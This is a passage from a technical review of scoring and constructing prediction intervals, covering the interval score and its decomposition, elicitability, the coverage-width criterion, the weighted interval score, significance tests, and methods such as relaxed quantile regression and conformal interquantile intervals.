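Allen and colleagues go further and split the average score into three parts:

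average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of one fixed interval, made from the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles of all the test outcomes. The other two parts come from recalibrating the forecasts with a method similar to the one used for reliability diagrams of single quantiles, which assumes only that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated intervals score than the fixed one, and miscalibration is how much worse the original intervals score than the recalibrated ones.

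On the Facebook data, locally scaled random forests gave fairly short intervals with 90% coverage, but their score was 7.56. Splitting the score gave high discrimination and high miscalibration, so the intervals reflected useful information about each post but their bounds were in the wrong places. On data about school achievement, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most of the eight methods, so those methods scored worse than the fixed interval. That comparison is slightly harsh on them, since the fixed interval uses test outcomes that no forecaster could have known. The split also needs at least about 500 cases, and the school data had 433.

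### Matching the score to the interval

A correct interval can get a worse score when the score doesn't suit it, as the two 90% intervals for the standard log-normal outcome show. The equal-tailed interval, from 0.19 to 5.18, has a width of 4.99 and an expected penalty of 3.44, for a score of 8.42. The shortest interval, from 0.04 to 3.61, has a width of 3.58 and an expected penalty of 5.61, for a score of 9.18. Both correctly cover 90% of outcomes. The shortest interval is 28% narrower, but its score is 9% worse because it leaves twice as many outcomes in the long upper tail.

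Askanazi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the target coverage is 75% and the outcome's density is highest at zero and falls steadily above it. The shortest interval has the right coverage, a width of 0.13 and a score of 0.29. They compare it with an equal-tailed interval whose bounds are both somewhat too high, so that it covers only 70% of outcomes and is 0.19 wide. The second interval still gets the better (lower) score, 0.26, because the score measures closeness to the equal-tailed quantiles.

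For any other fixed pair of levels, the matching score uses the pinball loss at those levels. Allen and colleagues scale the two losses so that a hit still costs exactly the width:

S(L, U; y) = ρ_{τL}(y − L)/τL + ρ_{τU}(y − U)/(1 − τU)

= (U − L) + (L − y)₊/τL + (y − U)₊/(1 − τU).

For levels 0.02 and 0.92, a unit of miss costs 50 below the interval and 12.5 above it. For levels 0.10 and 0.975, the penalties are 10 and 40, the same costs that led to that pair when choosing the nominal level. The table applies three such scores to three log-normal intervals, all with 90% coverage:

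| Interval | Width | Score for 0.05 and 0.95 | Score for 0.02 and 0.92 | Score for 0.0005 and 0.9005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 (equal-tailed) | 4.99 | **8.42** | 7.24 | 12.4 |
| 0.02 and 0.92 | 3.95 | 8.74 | **6.97** | 7.7 |
| 0.0005 and 0.9005 (shortest) | 3.58 | 9.18 | 7.08 | **6.4** |

Each score is lowest for the interval with the matching levels. Only scores in the same column are comparable. If forecasters could choose the pair of levels used to score them, three with perfect knowledge who chose different pairs would get 8.42, 6.97 and 6.4, and their ranking would depend only on those choices.

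The last column also has a practical weakness. Each unit by which an outcome falls below the interval adds about 2,000 to the score, so in a test set of ordinary size the average depends on whether one or two very low outcomes occur. If the outcome has a hard minimum and the lower bound equals it, the analyst can score only the upper bound.

### Elicitable and non-elicitable intervals

A quantity is elicitable if some score makes the true value, and only that value, the best report on average. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because each of its bounds minimizes its own expected pinball loss. Brehmer and Gneiting show that many other scores also elicit this interval. For example, if outcomes are positive, one can take logarithms of the outcome and both bounds before computing the interval score.

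Two requirements leave the interval score as the only choice, apart from multiplying it by a constant or adding a term that depends only on the outcome. The score must penalize a miss above the interval the same as an equal miss below it, and it must not change when the outcome and both bounds shift by the same amount. Brehmer and Gneiting prove the same result if, instead of meeting the shift condition, the score is smooth and changes in proportion when the units change. For an asymmetric pair of quantile levels, either the shift condition or this alternative still leads to pinball losses, but the relative weight of the two bounds remains open. The weights 1/τL and 1/(1−τU) are a convenient choice.

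The modal interval, the interval of a given length with the highest coverage, is also elicitable. Its score is 0 for a miss and −1 for a hit, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only score that elicits it. A company comparing two ways of choosing two-hour delivery windows therefore only needs to count how many deliveries fell inside the windows each method chose.

The shortest interval is not elicitable for many practically relevant classes of distributions. The proof relies on mixtures. Consider two distributions, A and B, with a target of 90%:

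- Under A, 90% of outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 1.
- Under B, 90% of outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.

If a small share λ of outcomes comes from B and the rest from A, the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 90%. The shortest interval with the required coverage then runs from 0 to 2, no matter how small λ is.

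Suppose some score always made the shortest interval the unique best report. Under A, the interval from 0 to 1 would have a lower expected score than the interval from 0 to 2, by a fixed margin. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under A and B, so this margin changes linearly as λ rises from zero. If λ is small enough, the interval from 0 to 1 must still have the lower expected score. But it is no longer the correct report under the mixture, so no such score exists.

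The example uses distributions with flat pieces and a gap. Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader classes, including single-peaked distributions of counts. They leave open whether a suitable score exists when every density is positive everywhere, as with mixtures of normal distributions. The difficulty disappears if all the distributions are symmetric with a single peak, because the shortest interval is then the equal-tailed one.

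An interval specified only as having "90% coverage and no unnecessary length" is not elicitable either. Competition organizers who ask for a 90% interval therefore have to specify which one.

For counts, even the equal-tailed interval may not be unique. In the earlier example with the values 0 to 3, there are four equal-tailed 80% intervals, with coverage from 80% to 100%. All four have an expected interval score of 3. The interval from 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while the one from 0 to 3 has a width of 3 and no penalty. The score therefore gives forecasters no incentive to report the narrower one. It still allows fair comparisons, whereas a test of exact coverage would eventually reject a perfect forecaster who reported any interval other than 1 to 2.

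### Comparing intervals with unknown levels

Askanazi and colleagues start from a harder problem. A researcher receives two long series of 90% intervals, doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters used, and must decide which series is better. They ask that a loss function for this purpose should:

- trade width against coverage, so that a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in the other;
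- never prefer an absurdly short interval to a correct one;
- have its lowest expected value at the shortest interval with the right coverage;
- require no knowledge of the true distribution or of the quantiles behind the intervals.

The second requirement rules out a loss equal to the width plus a fixed penalty for any miss. Under that loss, reporting no range at all scores best once the outcome is variable enough, as the earlier example showed. This is known as Casella's paradox.

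Changing the penalty to suit each distribution would fix this loss, but the researcher would have to know the distribution. Askanazi and colleagues find the same conflict in every popular approach they examine, and call the problem "perhaps unsolvable". Brehmer and Gneiting's result largely confirms this, since a loss that met the last two requirements would make the shortest interval elicitable, which would contradict their result.

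Askanazi and colleagues suggest replacing intervals with forecasts of the whole distribution, which are easier to compare. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard full distributions as the ideal, but they support equal-tailed intervals and the interval score for anyone who uses intervals. Their advice is easier to follow when whoever requests the forecasts can state the two quantile levels beforehand, which is usually possible. Someone who receives intervals from unknown sources cannot do this and can only report width and coverage separately, leaving readers to weigh them.

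### The coverage-width criterion

Engineers often use a different measure, the coverage-width criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced around 2010. With W as the normalized mean width and C as the empirical coverage,

CWC = W if C ≥ 1−α, and W·(1 + e^{η(1−α−C)}) if C < 1−α.

Lower values of the criterion are better. The constant η sets how severe the penalty for low coverage is, and *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives 50 to 100 as its typical range.

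The CWC jumps when coverage falls below the target. With η = 50 and 1,000 test cases, it equals the width if a 90% interval covers 900 outcomes, but 2.05 times the width if it covers 899. Even a perfect 90% interval covers fewer than 900 almost half the time, so chance alone can double its CWC. At 88% coverage the factor is 3.7, so for a standard normal outcome the central 88% interval has a CWC about 3.5 times that of the central 90% interval. Its expected interval score is only 0.4% higher, which better reflects how little the two intervals differ.

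A forecaster can also get a perfect CWC of zero by always reporting a single point, since a width of zero times any factor is zero. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) proposes a version with a small added constant to prevent this.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that a forecaster can game the CWC while meeting the coverage target. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and tend to be near one end or the other, with density 12(x − ½)². The correct equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is its width, 0.966. Another forecaster reports the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten, and the single point 0.5 the rest of the time. These useless intervals also cover 90% of outcomes, and they get a lower, and therefore better, CWC,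 equal to their average width of 0.9.

The interval score reverses the ranking. The correct interval has an expected score of 0.98. Outcomes lie an average of 0.375 from 0.5, so reporting that single point has an expected score of 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. The gamed intervals therefore have an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65.

The density in this example is unusual because it is lowest in the middle. If every case had the same normal distribution, mixing wide and narrow intervals would raise the average width needed for 90% coverage. But most real data vary in spread, so a forecaster can reduce the CWC by accepting lower coverage in the harder cases, where coverage takes the most width. In the two-group example, plain CQR covers only 85% of the harder group, yet it has a lower CWC than intervals with 90% coverage in both groups.

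Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion*, replied with a short analysis of how the CWC had affected their intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate them. The criterion remains in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary measure, with η = 50. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to choose how smooth its fitted curves should be, and sets η to only 20 so that a much shorter interval can score better despite slightly low coverage.

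More recently, Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 data sets, some of them deliberately miscalibrated, and found the CWC to be one of the two most dependable. They judged a metric partly by whether it ranked the data sets in a similar order to the others. A criterion can do well on that test and still give better scores to the wrong intervals when it is used to train or select a model, which is the danger Pinson and Tastu describe. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers both the CWC and the interval score and finds the interval score the closer fit to its aims. For equal-tailed intervals there is little reason to choose the CWC, since the interval score is just as easy to compute and has no constant to tune.

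### Scoring several levels at once

A forecaster who publishes several equal-tailed intervals can combine their scores. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score for a median m and K intervals with miss probabilities α₁ to α_K:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2)·IS_k] / (K + ½).

The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the interval score, which leaves the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two bounds. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average pinball loss over the median and the 2K bounds, with equal weight on each quantile's loss. Without the weights, a 98% interval would dominate the total, because each unit by which an observation falls outside it adds 100 to its score.

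Suppose the median forecast is 360, the 50% interval runs from 335 to 385 and the 90% interval from 300 to 420. The outcome is 435:

| Part | Score | Weight | Weighted width | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 75 | 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 50% interval | 50 + 4 × 50 = 250 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 90% interval | 120 + 20 × 15 = 420 | 0.05 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | | | 18.5 | 102.5 |

Dividing by 2.5 gives 7.4 for width and 41.0 for the penalty, which add up to a weighted interval score of 48.4. The outcome was above the forecasts, so the whole penalty counts as underprediction. An outcome of 285 would have produced an equal penalty, counted as overprediction. Averaging width, underprediction and overprediction separately over many forecasts shows whether a method does badly because its intervals are too wide, too low or too high.

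Bracher and colleagues apply this to two models that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016–17 American season. The models' intervals were similar in width, but the first model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the second's covered all of them. The first model was better on coverage alone, but it had larger penalties and a worse average score, 0.35 percentage points compared with 0.25. Narrowing the second model's intervals might have improved its score further.

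As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates a whole forecast distribution F:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = 2·∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − q_τ) dτ.

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, so the first integral measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a step function at the outcome y. If the forecast is a single point, the CRPS is the absolute error. For 26 influenza models, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and a weighted interval score computed from 23 quantiles.

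Both scores depend on how far the outcome was from the forecast. The logarithmic score, a common alternative for full distributions, depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. If the count were hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

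### Testing a difference in scores

Average scores vary by chance, and interval scores vary a lot because a few outcomes far outside the interval account for much of the total. In the log-normal example, the score of a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 25 for the equal-tailed interval and 30 for the shortest one, while their expected scores differ by only 0.76.

The comparison should therefore use the difference in scores for each case. An outcome far above both intervals gives both a high score, and most of that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The differences have a standard deviation of 7.6. With 1,000 independent cases, the standard error of the average difference is 7.6/√1,000, or 0.24, so a difference of 0.76 is about three standard errors from zero. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 1.24, which is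 larger than the difference itself. With paired scores, a test at the 5% level needs about 800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.76.

For forecasts made over time, Bracher and colleagues name the Diebold–Mariano test as the most common choice. With d̄ as the average of n score differences, its statistic is

d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1}).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ_k is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. The covariance terms allow for overlapping forecast periods. In large samples, a test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

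Suppose 250 forecasts have an average difference of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.16 and the statistic is 2.5. If overlap makes V twice γ₀, the standard error rises to 0.22 and the statistic falls to 1.8, which is no longer significant.

Bracher and colleagues point out that the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many places at once. Scores from different places on the same day can be correlated, just as misses can, so a cautious analyst averages the score differences across all places on each date and applies the test to those averages.

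Averaging also gives more influence to places with large outcomes and to distant horizons, where errors are usually larger. Bracher and colleagues defend the extra weight on large outcomes, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. They recommend inspecting the average for each horizon separately. *conformalForecast* (2026) shows why in a comparison of 90% intervals for New South Wales, in which one method had the narrowest intervals at the shortest horizon and the widest at the longest.

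## Finding narrower intervals by search or direct training

An asymmetric pair of quantile levels can give a much narrower interval than equal tails, but the best pair depends on a distribution that the analyst has to estimate. The analyst can estimate many quantiles and search for the narrowest pair that spans 1−α, or train a model to output a narrow interval directly, without fixing any levels. For many classes of distributions, no score reliably rewards the shortest interval, so both approaches need another way to balance width against coverage, and both can produce intervals with too little coverage.

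### Searching many quantiles for the narrowest pair

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, proposed simultaneous quantile regression, which trains one neural network to estimate every quantile. The network takes the level τ as an extra input. Training repeatedly draws τ at random between 0 and 1 and applies the pinball loss at each value. Afterwards, the analyst can set τ to any level to get that quantile for any case.

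To find a narrow 90% interval for a case, the analyst estimates the quantiles at β and β + 0.9 for many values of β between 0 and 0.1, then keeps the pair with the smallest gap between them. The search runs separately for each case, so the chosen β can change with the skew of the distribution.

*Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (Su, Ting and Ansel, 2018) instead uses an exhaustive grid search to find one pair of quantile levels for a whole data set. It then stretches or shrinks every interval about its midpoint by a common factor k to reach the target coverage. CQR-r makes the same adjustment, with k = 1 + 2c.

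For data on the release years of 515,345 songs, the search selected levels 0.2 and 0.65 for a 70% interval, and 0.2 and 0.75 for an 80% interval. These pairs span only 0.45 and 0.55, and stretching the intervals raises their coverage to the target. The levels therefore don't show how many outcomes will fall below and above the final interval. After stretching, the selected pairs gave narrower intervals than symmetric pairs did, but the grid search made quantile regression slow to train.

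### Why the narrowest pair covers too little

The pair with the narrowest estimated interval tends to be one that estimation error has made too narrow. Suppose ten pairs all have a true width of 10, and each estimated width has an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The narrowest of the ten then has an average width of 8.5. If the outcome is uniformly distributed, coverage falls in proportion, from 90% to 76%. In practice, neighbouring pairs share much of their error, so a search over ten pairs has fewer than ten independent chances to select an interval that is too narrow.

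Pouplin and colleagues tested a search of this kind on nine data sets, using a network designed to keep its quantiles from crossing. The network's equal-tailed 90% intervals covered 81% of outcomes on average, and its narrowest intervals covered 67%. Errors in the quantiles therefore reduced coverage by about 9 percentage points, and the search reduced it by a further 13.

With simultaneous quantile regression, the search did more damage at lower levels. The table averages the coverage that Pouplin and colleagues report for the same nine data sets:

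| Nominal level | Equal-tailed pair | Narrowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| 70% | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 51.1% | 40.7% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 18.9% |

This is probably because β can take any value from 0 to α, so the search covers more pairs when the nominal level is lower.

Learning every quantile also seems to have made the estimates worse. On robot arm position data, the narrowest pairs had an average width of 1.10 and covered 85.5% of outcomes. A network of the same size trained only on levels 0.05 and 0.95 produced intervals with an average width of 0.50 that covered 91.9%. Across 12 data sets, the search narrowed the 90% intervals from simultaneous quantile regression by a median of only 5%, far too little to offset a difference this large.

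Choosing one pair of quantile levels for the whole data set reduces the selection effect, because errors in the widths of individual cases partly cancel in the average. After any search, a conformal correction on data not used in the search restores marginal coverage. The correction also widens the intervals, so the analyst should measure the saving in width after applying it.

### Relaxed quantile regression

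Relaxed quantile regression (RQR), the method that Pouplin and colleagues propose, trains a model to output two bounds without saying which quantiles they should be. Its loss depends on the product

κ = (Y − L)(Y − U),

which is negative if the outcome is inside the interval and positive if it is outside. The loss is

(1−α)·κ if κ ≥ 0, and −α·κ if κ < 0.

For a 90% interval from 300 to 420, an outcome of 435 gives κ = 135 × 15 = 2,025 and a loss of 1,823. An outcome of 400 gives κ = 100 × (−20) = −2,000 and a loss of 200. Swapping L and U leaves κ unchanged, so crossed bounds are harmless, and the analyst reports the smaller output as the lower bound.

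To see which interval this loss selects, write μ for the mean of the outcome, p for the coverage, and μ_in for the mean of the outcomes inside the interval. The expected loss is

(1−α)·E[κ] − E[κ·1{L ≤ Y ≤ U}].

Setting its derivatives with respect to L and U to zero gives

(1−α)(U − μ) + p(μ_in − U) = 0

and (1−α)(L − μ) + p(μ_in − L) = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1−α−p)(U − L) = 0, so the coverage p is 1−α, as Pouplin and colleagues prove. Substituting p = 1−α into either equation gives μ_in = μ. The loss therefore leads to an interval with the right coverage in which the outcomes inside have the same mean as all outcomes.

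For a symmetric outcome with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval meets this condition. For a skewed outcome, the condition moves the interval in the wrong direction. The standard log-normal has a mean of 1.65, but the outcomes inside its equal-tailed 90% interval have a mean of 1.35, because the interval leaves out the largest values. Raising that mean to 1.65 requires including nearly all of the upper tail.

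If a and b are the logarithms of the bounds, the condition is a + b = 1, whereas the equal-tailed interval has a + b = 0 and the shortest interval has a + b = −2. At 90%, the RQR interval runs from 0.26 to 10.4, which is twice as wide as the equal-tailed interval and nearly three times as wide as the shortest one.

### What the width penalty does

Pouplin and colleagues add a penalty of λ(U − L)²/2 to favour narrower intervals. Repeating the subtraction with this term gives a coverage of 1−α−2λ. They therefore replace the target 1−α in the loss with 1−α+2λ, which restores the coverage to 1−α.

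The two changes together have a simpler form. If M is the midpoint of the interval,

κ = (Y − M)² − (U − L)²/4.

Raising the target by 2λ adds 2λκ to the loss, which equals 2λ(Y − M)² − λ(U − L)²/2. The second part cancels the width penalty exactly. What remains is the original RQR loss plus

2λ(Y − M)².

This is a squared error for the midpoint, so the penalty pulls the midpoint towards the mean of the outcome. It narrows the interval only if an interval centred nearer the mean happens to be narrower. For the standard log-normal at 90%, it usually is:

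| λ | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 to 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 0.13 | 0.19 to 5.18 (equal-tailed) | 4.99 |
| 0.71 | 0.10 to 3.82 | 3.72 |
| 1.35 | 0.04 to 3.61 (shortest) | 3.58 |
| Very large | −0.30 to 3.60 | 3.91 |

One value of λ gives the shortest interval, but only by coincidence, and the analyst would have to find it by trial and error. At the 50% level, no value of λ gives the shortest interval. The best interval the penalty can produce is centred on the mean and runs from 0.65 to 2.65. Its width of 1.99 is 37% more than the equal-tailed width of 1.45 and more than twice the shortest width, 0.92. The shortest 50% interval lies near the peak of the density, well below the mean.

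### How RQR performed

Pouplin and colleagues first tested RQR on simulated noise with 80% intervals. For normal noise, plain quantile regression and RQR with or without the penalty all gave a width of 0.26. For skewed noise from a truncated normal distribution, the width was 1.61 for plain quantile regression, 1.72 for RQR without the penalty, and 1.50 for RQR with it. Coverage was between 80% and 81% for all three. RQR's intervals were therefore 7% narrower than the equal-tailed intervals from plain quantile regression with the penalty, and 7% wider without it.

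They then compared the methods on 12 real data sets at 90%. A method passed on coverage if it came within 2.5 percentage points of the target, after allowing for sampling error:

| Method | Data sets with acceptable coverage | Narrowest or tied |
|---|---|---|
| RQR with the penalty | 12 | 9 |
| Plain quantile regression, equal tails | 12 | 8 |
| Simultaneous quantile regression, equal tails | 9 | 0 |
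| Simultaneous quantile regression, narrowest pair | 5 | 1 |

RQR's intervals were modestly narrower than equal-tailed ones, partly because they covered fewer outcomes. The largest reductions in width were 21% for the energy use of buildings, 16% for the robot arm and 7% for protein structure. On these three data sets, RQR's coverage was 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points lower than that of plain quantile regression. If the outcomes were normally distributed, this difference alone would explain about half of the first two reductions and most of the third.

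At lower levels, plain quantile regression usually gave narrower intervals. Its average width was smaller on eight of nine data sets at 70%, six at 50% and eight at 30%, although it covered too few outcomes on two of them. This fits the log-normal calculation, in which centring an interval on the mean does more harm at lower levels.

Pouplin and colleagues also state that RQR's coverage is right on average for any sample size. But their proof treats the fitted bounds as if they didn't depend on the training data, so it doesn't rule out the usual shortfall in coverage from estimation error. RQR intervals still need a check on new data, and preferably a conformal correction.

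The analyst can also replace the width penalty with one that discourages any correlation between an interval's width and whether it misses the outcome. On eight of nine test data sets, adding this penalty to RQR gave a weaker correlation than adding it to ordinary quantile regression. The resulting intervals can be wider, because this penalty promotes even coverage instead of narrowness.

### Losses that minimise width directly

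Su and colleagues trained a network on the width itself. Their method, expanded interval minimization, adjusts the coverage within each batch of training cases:

1. For each case, calculate how far the interval would have to stretch or shrink about its midpoint to just reach the outcome.
2. Find the common factor k that would make a share 1−α of the batch's intervals contain their outcomes.
3. Change the network to reduce k times the total width of the batch's intervals.

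If k came from a single case, only that case would influence how k changes, so k is the average of the factors of several cases near the required percentile. Large batches also help because they give a steadier estimate of coverage.

The comparison used the song data and the sale prices of 634,328 internet domain names, a highly skewed outcome with a median of $1,000 and a mean of $1,971. All the methods had their intervals stretched to the same coverage. Compared with quantile regression at the levels chosen by grid search, the new loss reduced the width by the following amounts:

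| Nominal level | Domain prices | Song years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 8% |
| 80% | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 21% | 5% |

A network trained for one level did badly at another. For domain prices, intervals from the network trained at 90% averaged $2,183 wide after being shrunk to 70% coverage, compared with $1,185 for the network trained at 70%. An analyst who wants several levels would therefore need a separate network for each.

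In 2018, Pearce and colleagues proposed a different loss, which adds the average width of the intervals that contain their outcomes to a penalty for low coverage in the batch. Intervals that miss their outcomes add nothing to the width term, so the loss doesn't limit their width. In tests by Pouplin and colleagues, this loss gave an average width of 1,077 on one data set, where the other methods' averages were below 1. The standard error was almost as large as the average, which suggests that a single training run caused the high average.

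Minimising the average width while controlling only marginal coverage also favours models that cover the difficult cases less often. In the earlier example of two groups with standard deviations of 1 and 4, covering 90% of each group gives an average width of 8.22. The smallest average width with 90% coverage overall is 7.66, but it requires covering 96.9% of the easier group and 83.1% of the harder one. The RQR loss doesn't favour this uneven coverage if the model is flexible enough, because the loss is smallest when coverage is right at every input.

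### Joining short pieces between quantiles

Some conformal methods build a narrow interval from many quantiles and correct its coverage in the same step. They divide the range of the outcome at quantiles with evenly spaced levels, often 100. Each piece between neighbouring quantiles should contain the outcome with the same probability, so a shorter piece indicates a higher density.

Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression*, keep every piece that is short enough:

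1. Fit the quantiles on the training data.
2. For each calibration case, record the length of the piece that contains the outcome.
3. Set the threshold t to the k-th smallest of these lengths, with the same rank k as in CQR.
4. For a new case, report all the pieces that are no longer than t.

The usual conformal proof guarantees marginal coverage.

The remaining pieces may not be adjacent. Suppose the fitted quantiles at levels 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 0, 2, 3, 6, 7.5 and 15, so the pieces have lengths 2, 1, 3, 1.5 and 7.5. With a threshold of 2, the pieces of length 2, 1 and 1.5 remain, which gives two ranges, from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 7.5.

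Separate ranges are useful if the outcome has two peaks, as in the earlier example with equal groups centred on 0 and 10. But errors in the quantiles can also make a piece near the middle look too long, which leaves a gap where none belongs. If the reader needs one interval, the analyst can fill the gaps. This cannot lower coverage, but it adds back some of the length that was saved.

Luo and Zhou illustrate the saving with an input x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome y with density 2y/x² between 0 and x. For 90% coverage, the average length is 0.376 with equal tails, 0.342 with the shortest interval for each x, and 0.317 with a common density threshold. The common threshold gives a shorter average length by letting coverage vary with x. Its interval runs from 0.548x² to x, so coverage is 1 − 0.3x², which falls from 100% near x = 0 to 70% at x = 1.

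They also compared the method with CQR and with conformal histogram regression, which Sesia and Romano proposed in 2021. The histogram method estimates the whole conditional distribution and looks for the shortest interval for each case. The table shows average lengths for the versions based on neural networks, with a 90% target. The last column gives the CQR widths from the earlier comparison by Sesia and Candès, on outcomes scaled in the same way:

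| Data set | Thresholded pieces | Histogram method | CQR | CQR in the earlier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.720 | 0.758 | 1.599 | 0.503 |
| Protein structure | 1.474 | 1.576 | 2.005 | 0.995 |
| Facebook comments, set 1 | 0.780 | 1.379 | 2.627 | 1.117 |
| House prices | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.851 | 0.477 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 1.795 | 2.602 | 2.923 | 2.300 |
| School achievement | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

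In Luo and Zhou's own tests, the thresholded pieces were shorter than CQR intervals on every real data set except school achievement, which has only 2,161 cases and 39 inputs. Their advantage is less clear over the well-tuned CQR intervals of Sesia and Candès: the pieces were shorter on seven of the 12 real data sets and longer on five. Sesia and Candès reported the best model and training share for each data set, which favours their figures. Even so, tuning can matter as much as the choice of conformal method.

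Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, propose a version, conformal interquantile regression (CIR), that always gives a single interval. It starts with the shortest piece and repeatedly adds the shorter of the two neighbouring pieces. Each calibration case's score is the number of pieces needed to reach its outcome. The k-th smallest score sets how many pieces to join for every new case.

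In the five-piece example, joining three pieces means starting with 2 to 3, adding 0 to 2, and then adding 3 to 6. The result is one interval from 0 to 6, with a length of 6, while the two separate ranges have a total length of 4.5. Growing the interval this way also keeps each interval inside the next, which the coverage proof requires. Because every case gets the same number of pieces, coverage would be about the same for every case if the quantiles were accurate.

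The scores are whole numbers, so many are tied and coverage tends to be slightly too high, by about half a percentage point with 100 pieces. A refinement called CIR+ breaks ties by the length of the last piece. The printed rule for a new case keeps the last piece if it is longer than a cut-off, which is the reverse of what the score implies. The mistake affects only one piece, so with 100 pieces it should change coverage by at most about a percentage point.

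Guo and colleagues varied the skewness of simulated outcomes, using 2,500 cases for training and 2,500 for calibration. Average widths at 90% were:

| Average skewness | CQR | Histogram method | CIR | CIR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 5.95 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 5.72 |
| 1.71 | 5.44 | 4.79 | 5.11 | 4.87 |
| 2.70 | 5.35 | 3.39 | 3.78 | 3.64 |

All the methods covered between 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes. CIR+ intervals were 32% narrower than CQR intervals for the most skewed outcomes but only 4% narrower for the least skewed. The histogram method gave the narrowest intervals throughout, but CIR+ needed less than 1% of its computing time. For the most skewed outcomes, coverage in the worst-covered part of the input space was 88.9% with CIR+ and 87.5% with CQR, so CIR+'s narrower intervals did not come from less even coverage.

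### Choosing the levels as part of the fit

Wind-power forecasters particularly want narrow intervals because output is often skewed and grid operators pay for reserve capacity to cover the range. They have worked on the problem since at least 2013, when Wan, Wu and colleagues published *Optimal prediction intervals of wind power generation*. *An Adaptive Bilevel Programming Model for Nonparametric Prediction Intervals of Wind Power* (2020) estimates the two quantile levels along with the model. An inner problem fits the quantiles at given levels, and an outer problem changes the levels to minimise the average width, subject to calibration.

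Solving the inner and outer problems together avoids a separate grid search. The model is an extreme learning machine, a neural network whose hidden weights are random, so only the output weights need fitting. This makes the inner problem simple enough to combine with the outer one. A branch-and-bound algorithm searches for the best solution by ruling out whole ranges of values at once. A related patent from Zhejiang University, *Chance constrained extreme learning machine method for nonparametric interval forecasting*, omits the levels and minimises width subject to a minimum coverage.

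Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems*, let the levels change with each forecast. A neural network takes recent electricity use as input and selects the lower level from a short list. For a 90% interval, a list of three would be 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075, with the upper level always 0.9 higher. Once the outcome is known, the interval's score gives the network feedback on its choice.

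This reward doesn't match the aim of finding the narrowest interval for a skewed outcome, because the expected interval score is lowest for the equal-tailed pair. With accurate quantiles, the network should therefore learn to pick 0.05 every time. An asymmetric choice can improve the score only by compensating for errors in the fitted quantiles. Rewarding narrow width subject to coverage, as the 2020 wind-power model does, would suit the aim better. In its abstract, the wind-power paper calls the traditional interval scores "prejudiced", which is fair to the extent that they favour equal tails.

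He, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Informed Prediction Intervals of Renewable Energy Generation for Robust OPF*, compared quantile regression with several directly trained intervals. They forecast the output of a wind farm a day ahead and used each interval to schedule generators and reserves on a small test network. Widths and scores are in units of the farm's capacity, and the target is 90%:

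| Training method | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 90.3% | 0.587 | 0.657 | $7,444 |
| Trade-off between coverage and width | 91.3% | 0.573 | 0.660 | $7,376 |
| Quality-driven loss | 93.4% | 0.545 | 0.669 | $7,416 |
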